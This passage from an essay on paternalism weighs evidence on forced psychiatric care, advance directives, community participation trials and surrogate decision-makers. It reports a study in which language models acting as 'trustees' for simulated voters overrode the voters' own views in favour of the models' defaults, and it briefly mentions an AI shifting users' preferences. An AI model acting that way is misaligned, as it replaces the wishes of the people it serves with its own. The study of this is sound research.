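Surveys also miss people who have left or died. The iaedp Foundation's *Involuntary Treatment of Patients with Eating Disorders* cites a study that followed anorexia patients for an average of nearly six years. By then, 12.7% of the detained patients had died, compared with 2.6% of the voluntary ones. The detained patients were probably more ill to begin with, so this doesn't show that detention caused the deaths. But a survey of the survivors would leave out the patients with the worst outcomes. Missing responses can also bias surveys against compulsion, because people who died after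 doctors respected their refusal can't say that the doctors should have intervened.

### A hospital that produces its own approval

Suppose a hospital detains two hundred people. One hundred are seriously ill and recover there, while the other hundred are healthy and were detained because of a clerical error. Staff treat any denial of illness as a symptom, so nobody notices the error. Each morning patients take turns explaining why they needed to come in, and those who explain it convincingly go home sooner. On visiting days, the relatives who signed the papers also tell them they needed to come in. Three months later, seventy people in each group say the hospital was right to detain them.

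Some of them are only pretending, and a confidential interview might reveal it. Others have come to believe it. To see what their approval is worth as evidence, compare how likely it is from a patient the hospital helped and from one it didn't:

odds that it helped, given approval = odds beforehand × P(approval | helped) / P(approval | not helped)

In this hospital, both probabilities are 0.7, so their ratio is 1, and a patient's approval is no evidence of whether the stay helped. If only ten of the healthy patients had approved, the ratio would be 7, and approval would be strong evidence that the stay helped.

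Real hospitals can create some of the same pressures even if none works like this. Half of the European patients were still in hospital when researchers asked for their opinion after one month. In *Clinical treatment interventions in personal recovery stories of patients*, a patient who had come to accept a forced admission explained, "If everyone says so, then who am I?" The patient had been confused at the time and may well have been right to trust other people's view of it. But the patient would probably have said the same thing if everyone else had been mistaken.

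An intervention can also change what people value without misleading them about any fact. A religious boarding school might do this, as might an AI system that gradually shifts its users' preferences. The pupils may sincerely approve of the school by standards it taught them, but they might have approved of a secular school just as sincerely if their parents had sent them there. If someone who gave up smoking after the Irish ban had already wanted to quit, their approval is more informative, because they are judging the ban by a standard they held before it.

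### What would make approval count

Approval is better evidence when people have a real chance to reverse the intervention. Before their referendum, Stockholm's voters had lived with the congestion charge and then without it, and the national parties had promised to respect the result. Opponents had asked for the referendum because they expected to win. The vote was less fair to people outside the city, who had no legal say. Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues report in *The Stockholm congestion charges* (2012) that about half of the neighbouring municipalities held their own votes. Most voters across the county opposed the charge, but the municipalities that voted were more hostile to it than those that didn't.

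Within a year, 11% of the patients in the English study had been readmitted voluntarily and 15% involuntarily. Choosing to return is a kind of endorsement, though someone who approved of their first stay may never need a second.

The people asking for approval should have no power over the person answering and no stake in the result. Gardner and colleagues came close to this by interviewing patients in confidence after discharge and introducing themselves as researchers. An interviewer should also ask separately whether someone needed treatment, whether it was right to force them, and whether anything gentler would have worked, because patients could approve of the treatment without approving of the force. Some patients in a study by Katsakou thought they had needed urgent treatment but that care in the community or a shorter voluntary stay might have been enough.

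Finally, planners should record a forecast before they act. Doctors could write down which patients they expect to approve, by what date, and what result would show they were wrong. Without a deadline, they can always answer a complaint by saying the patient needs more time. An English hospital that had predicted majority approval after a year would have had to explain why only 40% approved. Researchers could also compare hospitals that detain people readily with those that rarely do, to learn how similar patients feel when nobody detains them.

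Even if all these conditions held and 63% of patients approved, more than a third would not have, and doctors can't be sure on admission which patients will approve. Majority approval might justify a short stay that prevents many deaths, but it would be a poor reason to detain people for months to relieve a mild depression.

### Consent given beforehand

People who expect to refuse help they will need can agree to it in advance. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses orders his crew to tie him to the mast before they pass the Sirens, and to ignore him if he begs them to let him go. A *self-binding directive*, sometimes called a Ulysses contract, lets people make a similar arrangement for psychiatric care. A woman with bipolar disorder might write, while she is well, that if she stops sleeping and starts giving away her savings, her doctors should admit her for up to three weeks, even if she objects. Dutch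 law has recognized such directives since 2008.

Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) surveyed people in the United Kingdom who said they had bipolar disorder. Of the 565 who wrote about their views on self-binding directives, 82% endorsed them, mostly because their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. Another 12% rejected the directives. Some of this group worried about how doctors would apply them, and others thought their judgments during an episode were valid too. The respondents had chosen to take part in an online survey about a hypothetical document, so their answers don't show how many would sign one.

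A directive lets doctors act on the patient's own decision rather than on a prediction, as the "thank you" theory has them do. In it she can also describe her warning signs and name any hospital or drug she would refuse. After each episode she can keep, change or cancel the directive. Renewing it after experiencing what it authorizes is much better evidence of endorsement than telling an interviewer that her doctors were right.

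Planning ahead may also reduce the need for force. In a French trial by Aurélie Tinland and colleagues (2022), peer workers who had been patients themselves helped some people with serious mental illness write down what care they wanted in a crisis. Over the following year, 27% of this group had a compulsory admission, compared with 40% of the control group. These directives mostly recorded wishes and did not bind anyone to treatment, so the trial doesn't show what happens when doctors use a directive to override a refusal.

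It is less clear that an earlier self should prevail when someone has changed their mind without being ill. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who plans to give the land he will inherit to the peasants but fears that he will lose his ideals. He signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can cancel, and he makes her promise not to cancel it even if he later asks her to. In middle age, he asks. Unlike the woman with bipolar disorder, who will probably return to the view she held when she wrote her directive, the nobleman may never return to his earlier view, so his wife has to choose between two lasting sets of values.

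Nobody can write a useful directive about an illness they have never had and don't expect, so directives do little for people in their first crisis. A hospital could also pressure patients into signing by offering them earlier discharge. Someone independent would need to confirm that the patient understood the directive and that discharge didn't depend on signing it.

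## Does involving recipients produce better results?

A patient who writes a self-binding directive helps decide her treatment in advance. Aid agencies try to give villages a similar say over wells, roads and welfare payments. Economists have tested whether this improves results, often by randomly assigning villages to different ways of making the same decision.

A better result can mean several things. Suppose the river town has to choose between household filters and a shared well. An outsider might judge the decision by how many children fall ill the following year. Residents might judge it by their own standards, such as whether they would serve the water to guests. They might also be more or less satisfied with the choice and how the town made it. Residents could be delighted with a new well even if as many children fell ill as before. Researchers who measured only satisfaction would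 count this as a success, but if they measured only illness, they would miss anything else the residents had gained.

### Choosing by vote or by meeting

Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, studied 49 Indonesian villages in a national programme that paid for small public works. Each village proposed two projects, a general one and one that only women chose. The options came from earlier meetings in the hamlets that make up each village. In 32 villages, representatives picked the projects at meetings, which typically drew about 48 people out of an average population of 2,200. In the other 17, selected at random, every adult could vote, and about 79% of eligible voters did. The ballots had a picture of each option, and most hamlets had their own polling station.

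Voting made almost no difference to the type of general project chosen. Roads and bridges were picked in 59% of the villages that voted and 61% of those that held meetings. But across both kinds of project, people in the voting villages were 21 percentage points more likely to say the choice matched their wishes, and 18 points more likely to expect to benefit personally. They were also 17 points more likely to say they would contribute to the project, mostly through labour. Their opinion of the village head and the president was no higher, so the vote had not simply made them feel better about government in general.

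But villagers cared even more about where a project would go than about its type, since a road two kilometres away is of little use. The votes did affect location, moving general projects towards smaller and more central hamlets and women's projects towards poorer ones. J-PAL's *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods in Indonesia*, a summary by a research network that runs such trials, reports that voting made the poorest hamlet 14 percentage points more likely to get the women's project. The women's projects also came closer to the types that village leaders preferred. Olken suggests that leaders may have had more influence over what the poorest hamlets proposed.

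To find out whether people were happier because they had got a better project, Olken used an equation of roughly this form:

satisfaction = *a* + *b* × vote + *c* × features of the project

Here *vote* is 1 in villages that voted and 0 in the others, so *b* is the difference in satisfaction between villages with similar projects. The features included whether the project was in the person's own hamlet and whether it was their favourite among the options. Voting raised people's rating of how well the project matched their wishes, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.059 when the equation left out the features and by 0.045 when it included them. On this measure, the choice of project explains about a quarter of the effect, and something else about the vote seems to explain the rest.

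The groups that became happier with each project were the ones that could vote on it, which supports this. Men and women could both vote on the general project, but only women could vote on the women's project.

Villagers gave these answers before any project was funded, and only 12 of the 49 general projects later received money. They were rating a proposal and how the village had chosen it. They might have felt differently after using the road for two rainy seasons, or after learning that it would not be built. Andrew Beath, Fotini Christia and Ruben Enikolopov later found that direct votes in Afghanistan raised satisfaction too, and that they reduced leaders' influence over the choice.

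### Who counts as poor

Olken had no outside measure of which project was best for a village. Such a measure is easier to find for decisions about who should receive money meant for the poor, because researchers can check how poor the chosen households are.

In *Targeting the Poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) did this in one neighbourhood in each of 640 Indonesian villages. The payment was about $3, a little more than a day's wage. In a third of the villages, officials used a *proxy means test*, a statistical formula that predicts a household's consumption from facts a surveyor can easily check. They recorded 49 of these facts for each household, such as what its roof was made of and whether it owned a motorbike. The formula accounted for about half of the variation in consumption between households.

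In another third of the villages, neighbours chose the recipients at a meeting by ranking every household from poorest to best off. A facilitator hung up a string to represent this range and held up two cards with families' names on them. People discussed which family was better off, and the facilitator attached the cards to the string in that order. They continued until every household had a place. In the remaining villages, neighbours ranked households the same way, but officials then used the formula to pick recipients from those near the bottom.

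Before the payments, Alatas and colleagues surveyed households' consumption and asked people to rank some of their neighbours in private. They counted it as an error when a household below a poverty line of about $2 per person per day was not paid, or when one above the line was paid.

| | Formula | Neighbours' ranking | Ranking, then formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly included or left out | 30% | 33% | 33% |
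| Correlation with private rankings by neighbours | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Neighbourhood heads who thought the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |

When poverty was measured by consumption, the neighbours identified poor households slightly less accurately than the formula, though the evidence for this difference is fairly weak. Most of their extra errors involved households near the poverty line. They were at least as good as the formula at finding the very poorest, and the methods reduced poverty by similar amounts in simulations with larger payments.

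The neighbours seem to have disagreed with the government about what poverty is. Lack of information is a less likely explanation, because their private rankings helped to predict consumption even after the researchers controlled for everything in the formula. Among households that consumed the same amount, neighbours ranked widows as poorer and families with influential relatives as richer, perhaps because those relatives could help in a bad year. They also ranked households that spent more on tobacco and alcohol as poorer, so they apparently did not treat the habit as a reason to deny a family money.

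Paying a widow whose consumption is just above the line is an error by the government's measure. Her neighbours could reply that the measure doesn't account for how easily she could fall below the line. Whether they are right depends partly on the payment's purpose, which a consumption survey cannot establish.

Neighbourhoods that made their own ranking sent in about 60% fewer complaints than those where officials used the formula. The combined method made as many errors as the neighbours' ranking and satisfied people less. Alatas and colleagues found no sign that leaders favoured their relatives, which the formula check in the combined method was meant to prevent. Leaders and their relatives were less likely to be paid when neighbours decided than when officials used the formula.

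People may have behaved well because $3 was not worth cheating for. *Community Targeting at Scale* (Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial from 2010–11 in which a place on the list was worth almost $1,000 over six years. Villagers started with a partial list from the formula and could add and remove names. The families they chose consumed about 10% more than those an up-to-date formula would have picked. As before, their choices agreed better with neighbours' private rankings, and people were more satisfied with the process. Unlike in the $3 trial, however, people who saw the final list did not want fewer changes to it when neighbours had made it.

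In 2020, Indonesia used a version of this method nationwide to distribute COVID-19 aid, and by November over 8 million households had received payments. The village head appointed a committee of at least three people, which drew up a list with neighbourhood leaders, and a public meeting then reviewed it. A household with twice the consumption of another had 38% lower odds of being selected, compared with 59% lower in the $3 trial and 68% lower in the $1,000 trial. The national figure is lower partly because families already receiving other aid, who included many of the poorest, were not eligible. When Sumarto and colleagues counted all government aid, the figure was 56%.

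The national scheme is good evidence that villages can direct money towards poorer people on a very large scale. It is weaker evidence about the effects of involving recipients, because most villagers could at most comment on a list their leaders had drawn up. Sumarto and colleagues also had no comparison group and no data on whether people were satisfied.

### Which decisions to share, and with whom

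Khwaja (2004), in *Is Increasing Community Participation Always a Good Thing?*, points out that involving people in a decision brings in their information and also gives them more influence over it. Their extra influence can make the result worse if someone else knows more than they do. Villagers know who has been widowed, for example, but an engineer may know better how thick a flood wall should be.

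*Can good projects succeed in bad communities?* (Khwaja, 2009) compares community participation with project condition across 132 projects in Baltistan, a mountainous region of northern Pakistan. Agencies had helped to build the projects, which included irrigation channels, roads and small hydroelectric plants, and communities had to maintain them. Engineers inspected each project and scored its condition from 0 to 100. A 10-point increase in participation in nontechnical decisions, such as which project to build and who could use it, was associated with a score 6 points higher. The same increase in participation in technical decisions, such as a project's design and scale, was associated with a score 4 points lower.

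Khwaja did not assign participation at random, but a third of the 99 communities had two projects to compare, so differences between well-run and badly run villages cannot explain the result. Agencies might still have involved people more in projects that were likely to do well anyway. The benefits of participation also seemed smaller in more unequal communities, where a meeting is less likely to represent everyone.

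Khwaja's distinction roughly matches the distinction between ends and means. A community decides what it wants, and an engineer works out how to build it. But some decisions are hard to divide this way. Where to put a well, for example, depends both on the ground and on whose land people feel free to cross.

*Community Participation in Decision-Making* (Madajewicz, Tompsett and Habib, 2017) describes a trial in Bangladesh that compared three ways of choosing sites for new sources of safe water. Villages could have the sources if they paid part of the cost. In some villages, staff from a non-profit organization gathered information from residents and then chose the sites. In others, the community chose in whatever way it liked. In the rest, the community chose at a meeting where women and poor residents had to be represented and everyone present had to agree.

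Access to safe water rose by 14 percentage points where staff decided, by 15 points where communities organized themselves, and by 26 points where communities followed the rules. According to the final version of the paper, published in 2021, delegating decisions to the community increased the use of safe water by about 80% relative to staff decisions, but only when the method limited the influence of local elites. This conclusion is taken from the paper's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economists' trials.

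Staff had put the water sources on public land to try to stop powerful families from taking them over. There was little public land, so people had to walk further. In villages that organized themselves, a few influential residents usually made the decisions, and one of them often paid the village's whole share. Other people then felt uncomfortable using what they saw as that person's well.

The unanimity rule made people bargain. They chose land belonging to owners with a reputation for letting others in, or got owners to promise access. Access also improved for people who did not use the new sources. Madajewicz and colleagues think these people probably agreed to the new sites in return for the right to use an existing well.

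If the trial had compared only the staff's decisions with those of self-organized communities, involving people would have appeared to make no difference. Few people might take part without rules about who must be present. J-PAL reports that in a different study in Bangladesh, only 6% of households had attended a village meeting in the previous six months.

In Indonesia, by contrast, who attended the meetings made little difference. Half of the villages that ranked their poor had invited only leaders, and they made no more errors than the villages that invited everyone. The researchers posted the list of recipients in public, where anyone could see if a leader's relative was on it. The owner of a well on private land, however, can control it for years. This difference could explain why attendance rules mattered more in Bangladesh, though neither trial tested it.

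A village can also choose a good site for a well and still get unsafe water. *Do Community Water Sources Provide Safe Drinking Water?* (Cocciolo, Ghisolfi and colleagues, 2021) reports water quality tests from another programme of community wells in Bangladesh. The wells reduced people's exposure to arsenic but not to faecal contamination. Residents could not have learned this through discussion, because contaminated water can look and taste clean.

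### Money, meetings and lasting change

Supporters of participation often hope for benefits beyond the project itself. They expect people who have run one project together to run others, and women and young people who have spoken up once to do so again. Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel tested this in Sierra Leone and published their results in 2012. A programme called GoBifo gave grants of nearly $5,000 each to 118 villages, selected at random from 236. Over several years, its facilitators helped the villages plan projects and urged them to include women and young people in decisions.

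By the end of the programme, the GoBifo villages had better public facilities and more trade than the others. To find out whether they also made decisions differently, the researchers watched how every village handled new choices, such as whether to take salt or batteries as a gift. Women and young people had no more influence in the GoBifo villages than elsewhere, even though the programme had spent years encouraging it.

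Casey, Glennerster and Miguel went back with Maarten Voors eleven years after the programme began. They found that the gains in facilities and trade had lasted, and they now also found modest improvements in local institutions. Sierra Leonean policymakers had predicted larger effects. Because the comparison villages had received no grant, the study can show that money and participation together were better than nothing, but not whether participation added anything to the money.

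The same four researchers also held a competition in which villages submitted proposals for infrastructure grants. In some villages, they used a short test to identify residents with strong management skills and encouraged the leaders to put those residents in charge. This cheap step improved the proposals more than GoBifo's long effort to broaden participation. Writing a proposal is closer to a technical task than choosing what to build, so the result fits Khwaja's.

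The wider evidence is similarly mixed. *Localizing Development* (2013), Ghazala Mansuri and Vijayendra Rao's review of more than 400 studies for the World Bank, found that involving communities modestly improved the quality of infrastructure and the management of shared resources. Participants tended to be richer, better educated and better connected than their neighbours, and were more often men. Projects that outsiders organized rarely built lasting cooperation. Mansuri and Rao concluded that participation works best when a responsive government supports and supervises it.

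A 2018 review by Howard White, Radhika Menon and Hugh Waddington, published by the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), covered 23 programmes of *community-driven development*, in which communities control the money for local projects. The programmes improved facilities such as schools, clinics and water supplies, and slightly improved health, but had little or no effect on social cohesion or governance. Many people knew about the programmes, but fewer went to meetings and fewer still spoke at them, and women dropped out at a higher rate than men at each stage. Most of the studies compared villages that had a programme with villages that had none, so they have the same limitation as the GoBifo trial.

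A broader 2019 review by Waddington and colleagues examined programmes that let citizens monitor or help run public services. These programmes often improved the quality of services and access to them, especially where citizens dealt directly with staff. They improved people's well-being much less unless someone also fixed other problems, such as a clinic's lack of supplies.

### Satisfaction when the choice stays the same

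Olken's main finding could mean that people value having a say, so the vote benefited villagers even when they would have got a similar road without it. It could also mean that a planner can make people more satisfied without improving anything else. For example, an agency that has already decided to build roads could let villagers vote between two roads and then report how satisfied they were. The vote would give the agency the kind of cover that the critics in Cooke and Kothari's collection described, and the survey results would strengthen it.

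Satisfaction rose only among people who could vote, which suggests that voting caused the increase but does not show that it benefited them. People may speak well of an option because they helped to choose it, or because it won. Olken makes a related point about his own survey. People named their favourite project after the village had picked one, so they may have wanted to look as if they had backed the winner.

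Some villagers may also have been pleased for reasons unrelated to the vote's fairness. In one village, the head persuaded one hamlet to vote for another's project by promising to lobby later for a road for the hamlet that gave up its vote. People in the voting villages were 34 percentage points more likely to say that someone had tried to win their support. Almost nobody reported receiving a gift or payment, but a survey could easily miss promises about future roads. If many people received such promises, they would have been right to expect a benefit, which would wrongly appear in Olken's equation as an effect of the voting itself.

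The Indonesian ranking trials suggest that people can be more satisfied without taking part themselves. When neighbours ranked the poor, 48% of households attended if everyone was invited and 18% if only leaders were, but people were equally satisfied either way. They may have preferred the resulting list, or liked knowing that someone local had made it. The $1,000 trial supports the second explanation, because people there preferred the process but wanted as many changes to the list as people in the villages that used the formula did.

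Researchers could test whether voting affects satisfaction apart from the result it produces. Suppose every village votes, and a public lottery then decides whether to follow the vote or the representatives' meeting. In many villages both would pick the same road. Researchers could then compare people who got that road because of the vote with people who voted the same way but got it because of the meeting. If the first group is more satisfied than the second, villagers care about having real power over the decision. If both groups are equally satisfied, and more so than people who never voted, an agency could raise satisfaction by holding a vote that has no effect on the decision.

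Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman used a similar design in a laboratory experiment published in 2010. Students voted on whether to change the rules of a game to encourage cooperation, and a computer sometimes overrode the vote. The new rules led to more cooperation when the students had voted them in than when the computer had imposed them, even among students who had voted the same way. Politeness towards an interviewer cannot explain the result, because the difference was in how the students played.

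Researchers could also ask what people would give up for a vote. They might offer villagers a choice between a $10,000 grant that representatives would spend and a $9,500 grant that everyone would vote on. Those who chose the smaller grant would either value the vote itself or expect it to lead to a better project, so researchers would need to ask them which. GlobalDev, a blog on development research, describes two experiments on what people in Bangladesh think of participation and concludes that they value inclusive institutions. Poor villagers might still prefer the extra $500, even if they care who decides.

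To check whether villagers' satisfaction is well founded, a planner could return once the road is in use, see who has turned up to maintain it, and tell people which options were left off the ballot. Villagers who still think the vote was fair after learning that the money could have paid for a clinic are giving the process their informed endorsement, while those who feel cheated may have been satisfied only because nobody had mentioned the clinic.

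## Can a planner know what recipients would want?

An agency can ask villagers whether they would rather have a road or a clinic. When a patient in a coma is on a ventilator, doctors in most American states ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, whether to keep it running. The surrogate is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made. Many surrogates have known the patient for decades. If even they predict the patient's wishes badly, a planner who has never met the recipients has reason to doubt its own predictions.

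### Relatives as predictors

Researchers test surrogates while the patient can still answer. They might ask the patient to imagine being months into a coma after a stroke, on a breathing machine and unlikely to wake up, and then ask whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart if it stopped. The surrogate separately guesses the patient's answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) combines the results of 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates guessed correctly about 68% of the time, and several studies found that doctors did worse. A more recent review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports a median accuracy of 71%, with results ranging from 33% to 100%.

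Even these figures can make surrogates look better informed than they are. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes a test with 200 pairs of patients and surrogates. In one scenario, the patient has had a stroke and can have a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. Surrogates guessed the patient's choice correctly in 96% of pairs. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who guessed that every patient wanted it would have done slightly better.

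Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The surrogates also answered "yes" 97.5% of the time. If both groups say yes that often, about 95.1% of pairs will agree by chance. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Here it is (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. When surrogates guessed whether the patient would join a certain kind of clinical trial, kappa was −0.02, so knowing the patient didn't make their guesses better than chance.

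Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates' predictions with those of a rule that ignores who the patient is. The rule predicts that people want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that they don't want it otherwise. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Surrogates presumably recognized some of the unusual preferences that the rule misses, but they must have made about as many extra mistakes about everyone else.

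There is only weak evidence that discussing a patient's wishes in advance makes surrogates more accurate. In the studies that Shalowitz and colleagues cover, surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than others, and neither were surrogates the patient had chosen. Two small studies from the 1990s in the dementia review found a benefit. In one, surrogates guessed better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, earlier research suggests that discussion mainly makes surrogates less likely to answer "I don't know". *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that past conversations gave people confidence that they were deciding correctly. Conversations may therefore make surrogates more confident without making them more accurate.

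People also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. A wife who remembers exactly what her husband said two years ago may still be wrong about what he would say now, as Mr. R.'s wife would have been.

### Planners who project their own ideals

Couples in the mixed-methods study thought a surrogate should follow the partner's wishes, but they couldn't entirely set aside their own. Surrogates have to make a decision, while other planners could leave the choice to the recipient.

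In an experiment reported in *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021), each participant decided which of three payment plans another person, the chooser, would be allowed to have. Every plan paid one sum that day and another six months later, and plans that paid more that day paid less in total. When one plan paid nothing that day and 15 euros later, 31% of participants removed a plan that paid 4 euros that day and 2 euros later. They could instead have advised against it by writing the chooser a message or clicking a button that marked the plan with a red asterisk.

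The participants who removed plans mostly believed they were helping. They seem to have disapproved of impatience in general, rather than wanting to protect choosers from the temptation of immediate cash. When Ambuehl and colleagues delayed all the payments, so that nobody could have cash that day, participants imposed slightly more patience than before.

A planner who knows little about a recipient can reason from her own case in two ways. She may assume that the recipient shares her weaknesses, and remove the option that she gives in to and regrets. Or she may assume that what she wants is right for the recipient too. In a laboratory game, participants who chose patiently for themselves imposed more patience on others, which fits the second pattern. Outside the laboratory, people who drank less were more willing to support higher alcohol taxes in a neighbouring country.

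Participants took some account of choosers' own views, imposing much more patience on those who said they were impatient and unhappy about it than on those who were content to be impatient. But they also wrongly expected other people to choose as they did, so a very patient participant underestimated how many people her restriction would stop from getting what they wanted.

Telling planners what recipients want may only partly solve this problem. In a later experiment, *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), people who could impose an option on someone else learned which option that person preferred, but they gave their own preference about as much weight as the other person's. Similarly, a health agency's staff might read a survey of the town's reasons for drinking from a river and still give too much weight to their own disgust.

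### How far information moves choices

A planner can tell people more and see what they choose, instead of predicting what they would choose if they knew more. Doctors do this with *decision aids*, which are booklets, videos or computer programs that explain a patient's options, with their risks and benefits, and help the patient work out what matters to them. A randomized trial can directly measure how far informed preferences differ from uninformed ones by comparing the choices of patients who receive an aid with those of patients who don't. This measure covers only the facts in the aid, not the full information that Railton imagined and Rosati and Sobel thought no adviser could have.

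*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review by the medical research network Cochrane, covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants. The aids raised patients' scores on knowledge tests by about 12 points out of 100 and nearly doubled the share who understood their risks accurately.

The aids changed patients' choices much less, and estimates of the change have shrunk. Suppose that 50 of every 100 patients would choose surgery without an aid. About 40 would choose it with one according to the 2014 edition of the Cochrane review by Stacey, Légaré and colleagues, and 43 according to the 2017 edition. *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries* (Cheng, Bansback and colleagues, 2023) combined 58 trials, and its estimate corresponds to 48 or 49, with a margin of error from 45 to 52. The reviews covered somewhat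 different operations, and Cheng and colleagues found that the effect varied with the type of surgery.

Screening shows a similar pattern. The 2017 Cochrane review found that decision aids made men about 12% less likely to have a blood test for prostate cancer. *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, found no clear effect of the aids on screening attendance, though people who used them knew more.

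Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in these averages, so a planner can't conclude from them that most people already choose what they would choose if informed. If 10 of 100 patients decide against surgery after watching a video and 10 others decide in favour, the overall rate stays the same even though 20 people changed their minds. The 2024 review found that patients with an aid were about 75% more likely to make a choice that matched their informed values. Some of them may have switched treatments, while others may have chosen the same treatment with a clearer idea of why they wanted it.

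This result makes it hard for a planner to act on informed preferences. The average effect is small, so a planner who assumed that informed patients would refuse surgery would be wrong about most of the people who now choose it. If many individuals do change their minds, the planner would have to predict which ones, and it can't do that from average effects. Giving everyone the video avoids the problem because each patient can watch it and then decide.

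### Language models as delegates and trustees

Language models might predict individuals' preferences better because they can process far more information about each person. Testing this requires separating a model's predictions of what someone wants from its assessments of what is good for them. Fulay and colleagues tried to do this with simulated American voters.

Researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 voters, then had four models vote on each voter's behalf. The models voted on ten contested issues, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and on five issues where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and water fluoridation. As a delegate, a model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how much a yes or a no would benefit the person at different times, and a formula turned the scores into a vote.

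One version of the formula uses two scores for each option:

*U* = *α* × short-term benefit + (1 − *α*) × long-term benefit

The trustee votes for whichever option has the higher *U*. Here a high *α* favours the short term. In the other version, the model scores six consecutive five-year periods, numbered from 0 to 5:

*U* = *u*₀ + *α u*₁ + *α*² *u*₂ + … + *α*⁵ *u*₅

In this version, *α* works the other way. At *α* = 0 only the first five years count, and at *α* = 1 all thirty years count equally. This reversal could confuse readers of one of the paper's charts, which labels its trustee only as *α* = 1. The text makes clear that this is the trustee that favours the long term.

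One simulated voter, Maria, is a Republican manager who cares for her elderly parents. Acting as her delegate, Claude Sonnet predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. Acting as her trustee, it scored a yes vote 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and a no vote 75 and 50. The two-score formula gives the short-term score a weight of *α*, so yes is worth 70 − 15*α* and no is worth 50 + 25*α*. Someone other than Maria sets *α*, and the trustee votes yes whenever it is below 0.5.

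On contested issues, models acting as trustees that favoured the long term moved towards the positions they supported by default, with no voter in mind. GPT-4o's votes agreed with its default position 63% of the time when it acted as a delegate and 83% when it acted as a trustee. For Claude Sonnet, the figures were 57% and 72%. Agreement rose by 13 points for Claude Haiku and 11 for GPT-4o mini, the two smaller models. Averaged across the models, support for more immigration rose from 59% when they acted as delegates to 92% when they acted as trustees.

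The shift differed greatly by party. Among Republican profiles, agreement with the models' defaults rose from 19% to nearly 62%, while among Democratic profiles it fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. The defaults were mostly liberal, so the models overrode the views of voters who disagreed with those defaults.

On issues where experts agree, trustees generally moved towards the expert position. For example, average support for limiting carbon emissions rose from about 75% to nearly 100%. This shift doesn't by itself support using trustees, because the models' default answers matched the experts' in almost every case, and a simple pull towards the default would have produced the same result. To rule out that explanation, researchers would need questions on which experts agree and the model's default answer is wrong.

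The exercise also leaves out some of what voters care about. Margaret, another Republican profile, is in poor health and helps to support her daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o predicted that she would oppose a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it scored her as better off with the pension in both the short and the long term, so it would vote yes no matter how much weight *α* gave to the future. The trustee prompts were about how much Margaret would benefit, but a person can vote against her own benefit on principle without being misinformed. The trustee therefore acted on an estimate of her welfare, which may differ from what she would want after careful thought.

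As a trustee, GPT-4o mini voted to raise tariffs on behalf of 97% of the profiles. When the researchers reversed the question, it voted to keep tariffs low on behalf of all of them. Apparently it tended to find benefits in whatever the question proposed.

These voters are fictional, so nobody can ask Maria whether she would have voted no, or whether she would be glad in ten years that someone had voted yes for her. Newer models have since replaced the four in the study and may behave differently. Better models would not necessarily drift less, though, since the larger models in the study mostly moved further from the delegate's votes than the smaller ones did.

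### Predicting one patient's wishes

Medical ethicists have proposed using language models to predict what a patient would want, which surrogates find hard. An earlier idea, the patient preference predictor, would have estimated a patient's wishes from surveys of people of similar age, sex and background. Critics replied that even if the predictor were accurate, it would fail to respect the patient because it would not use the patient's own reasons.

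*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model on material from the individual instead. This might include emails, blog posts, health records, past treatment decisions and answers to questions about hypothetical illnesses. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how strongly, and how they would want others to make the decision. Even if most young women would refuse tube feeding in a permanent vegetative state, a model trained on one young woman's writing might predict that she would want it.

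Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, write that they have not yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype of a personalised preference predictor. They cite a similar system, built by Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and others, that was right up to 70.6% of the time, which is close to the usual figure for relatives. They also cite a model built from interviews that predicted people's attitudes and values with an accuracy of "about 85%". That figure appears to come from a study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, in which the model matched participants' survey answers about 85% as well as the participants themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later.

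Nobody can fully check a prediction of what an unconscious patient would want. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, the patient can't say whether the prediction was right. A patient who recovers can say, but the illness may have changed their preferences. Researchers can compare the model's predictions with what healthy people say they would want if they were ill, as they do to test surrogates' predictions, but this doesn't show what the patient would want with better information.

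Earp and colleagues describe a suggestion that avoids part of the problem. While a patient is well, the model could draft their advance directive for them to correct and approve. Doctors would then be acting on the patient's own decision, as with a self-binding directive.

Families, too, may care about more than accuracy. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had been surrogates. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made, even if the patient would have preferred otherwise.

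### Who is right when they disagree?

A simple calculation shows why a planner that becomes more accurate than the people it serves should not necessarily overrule them whenever they disagree.

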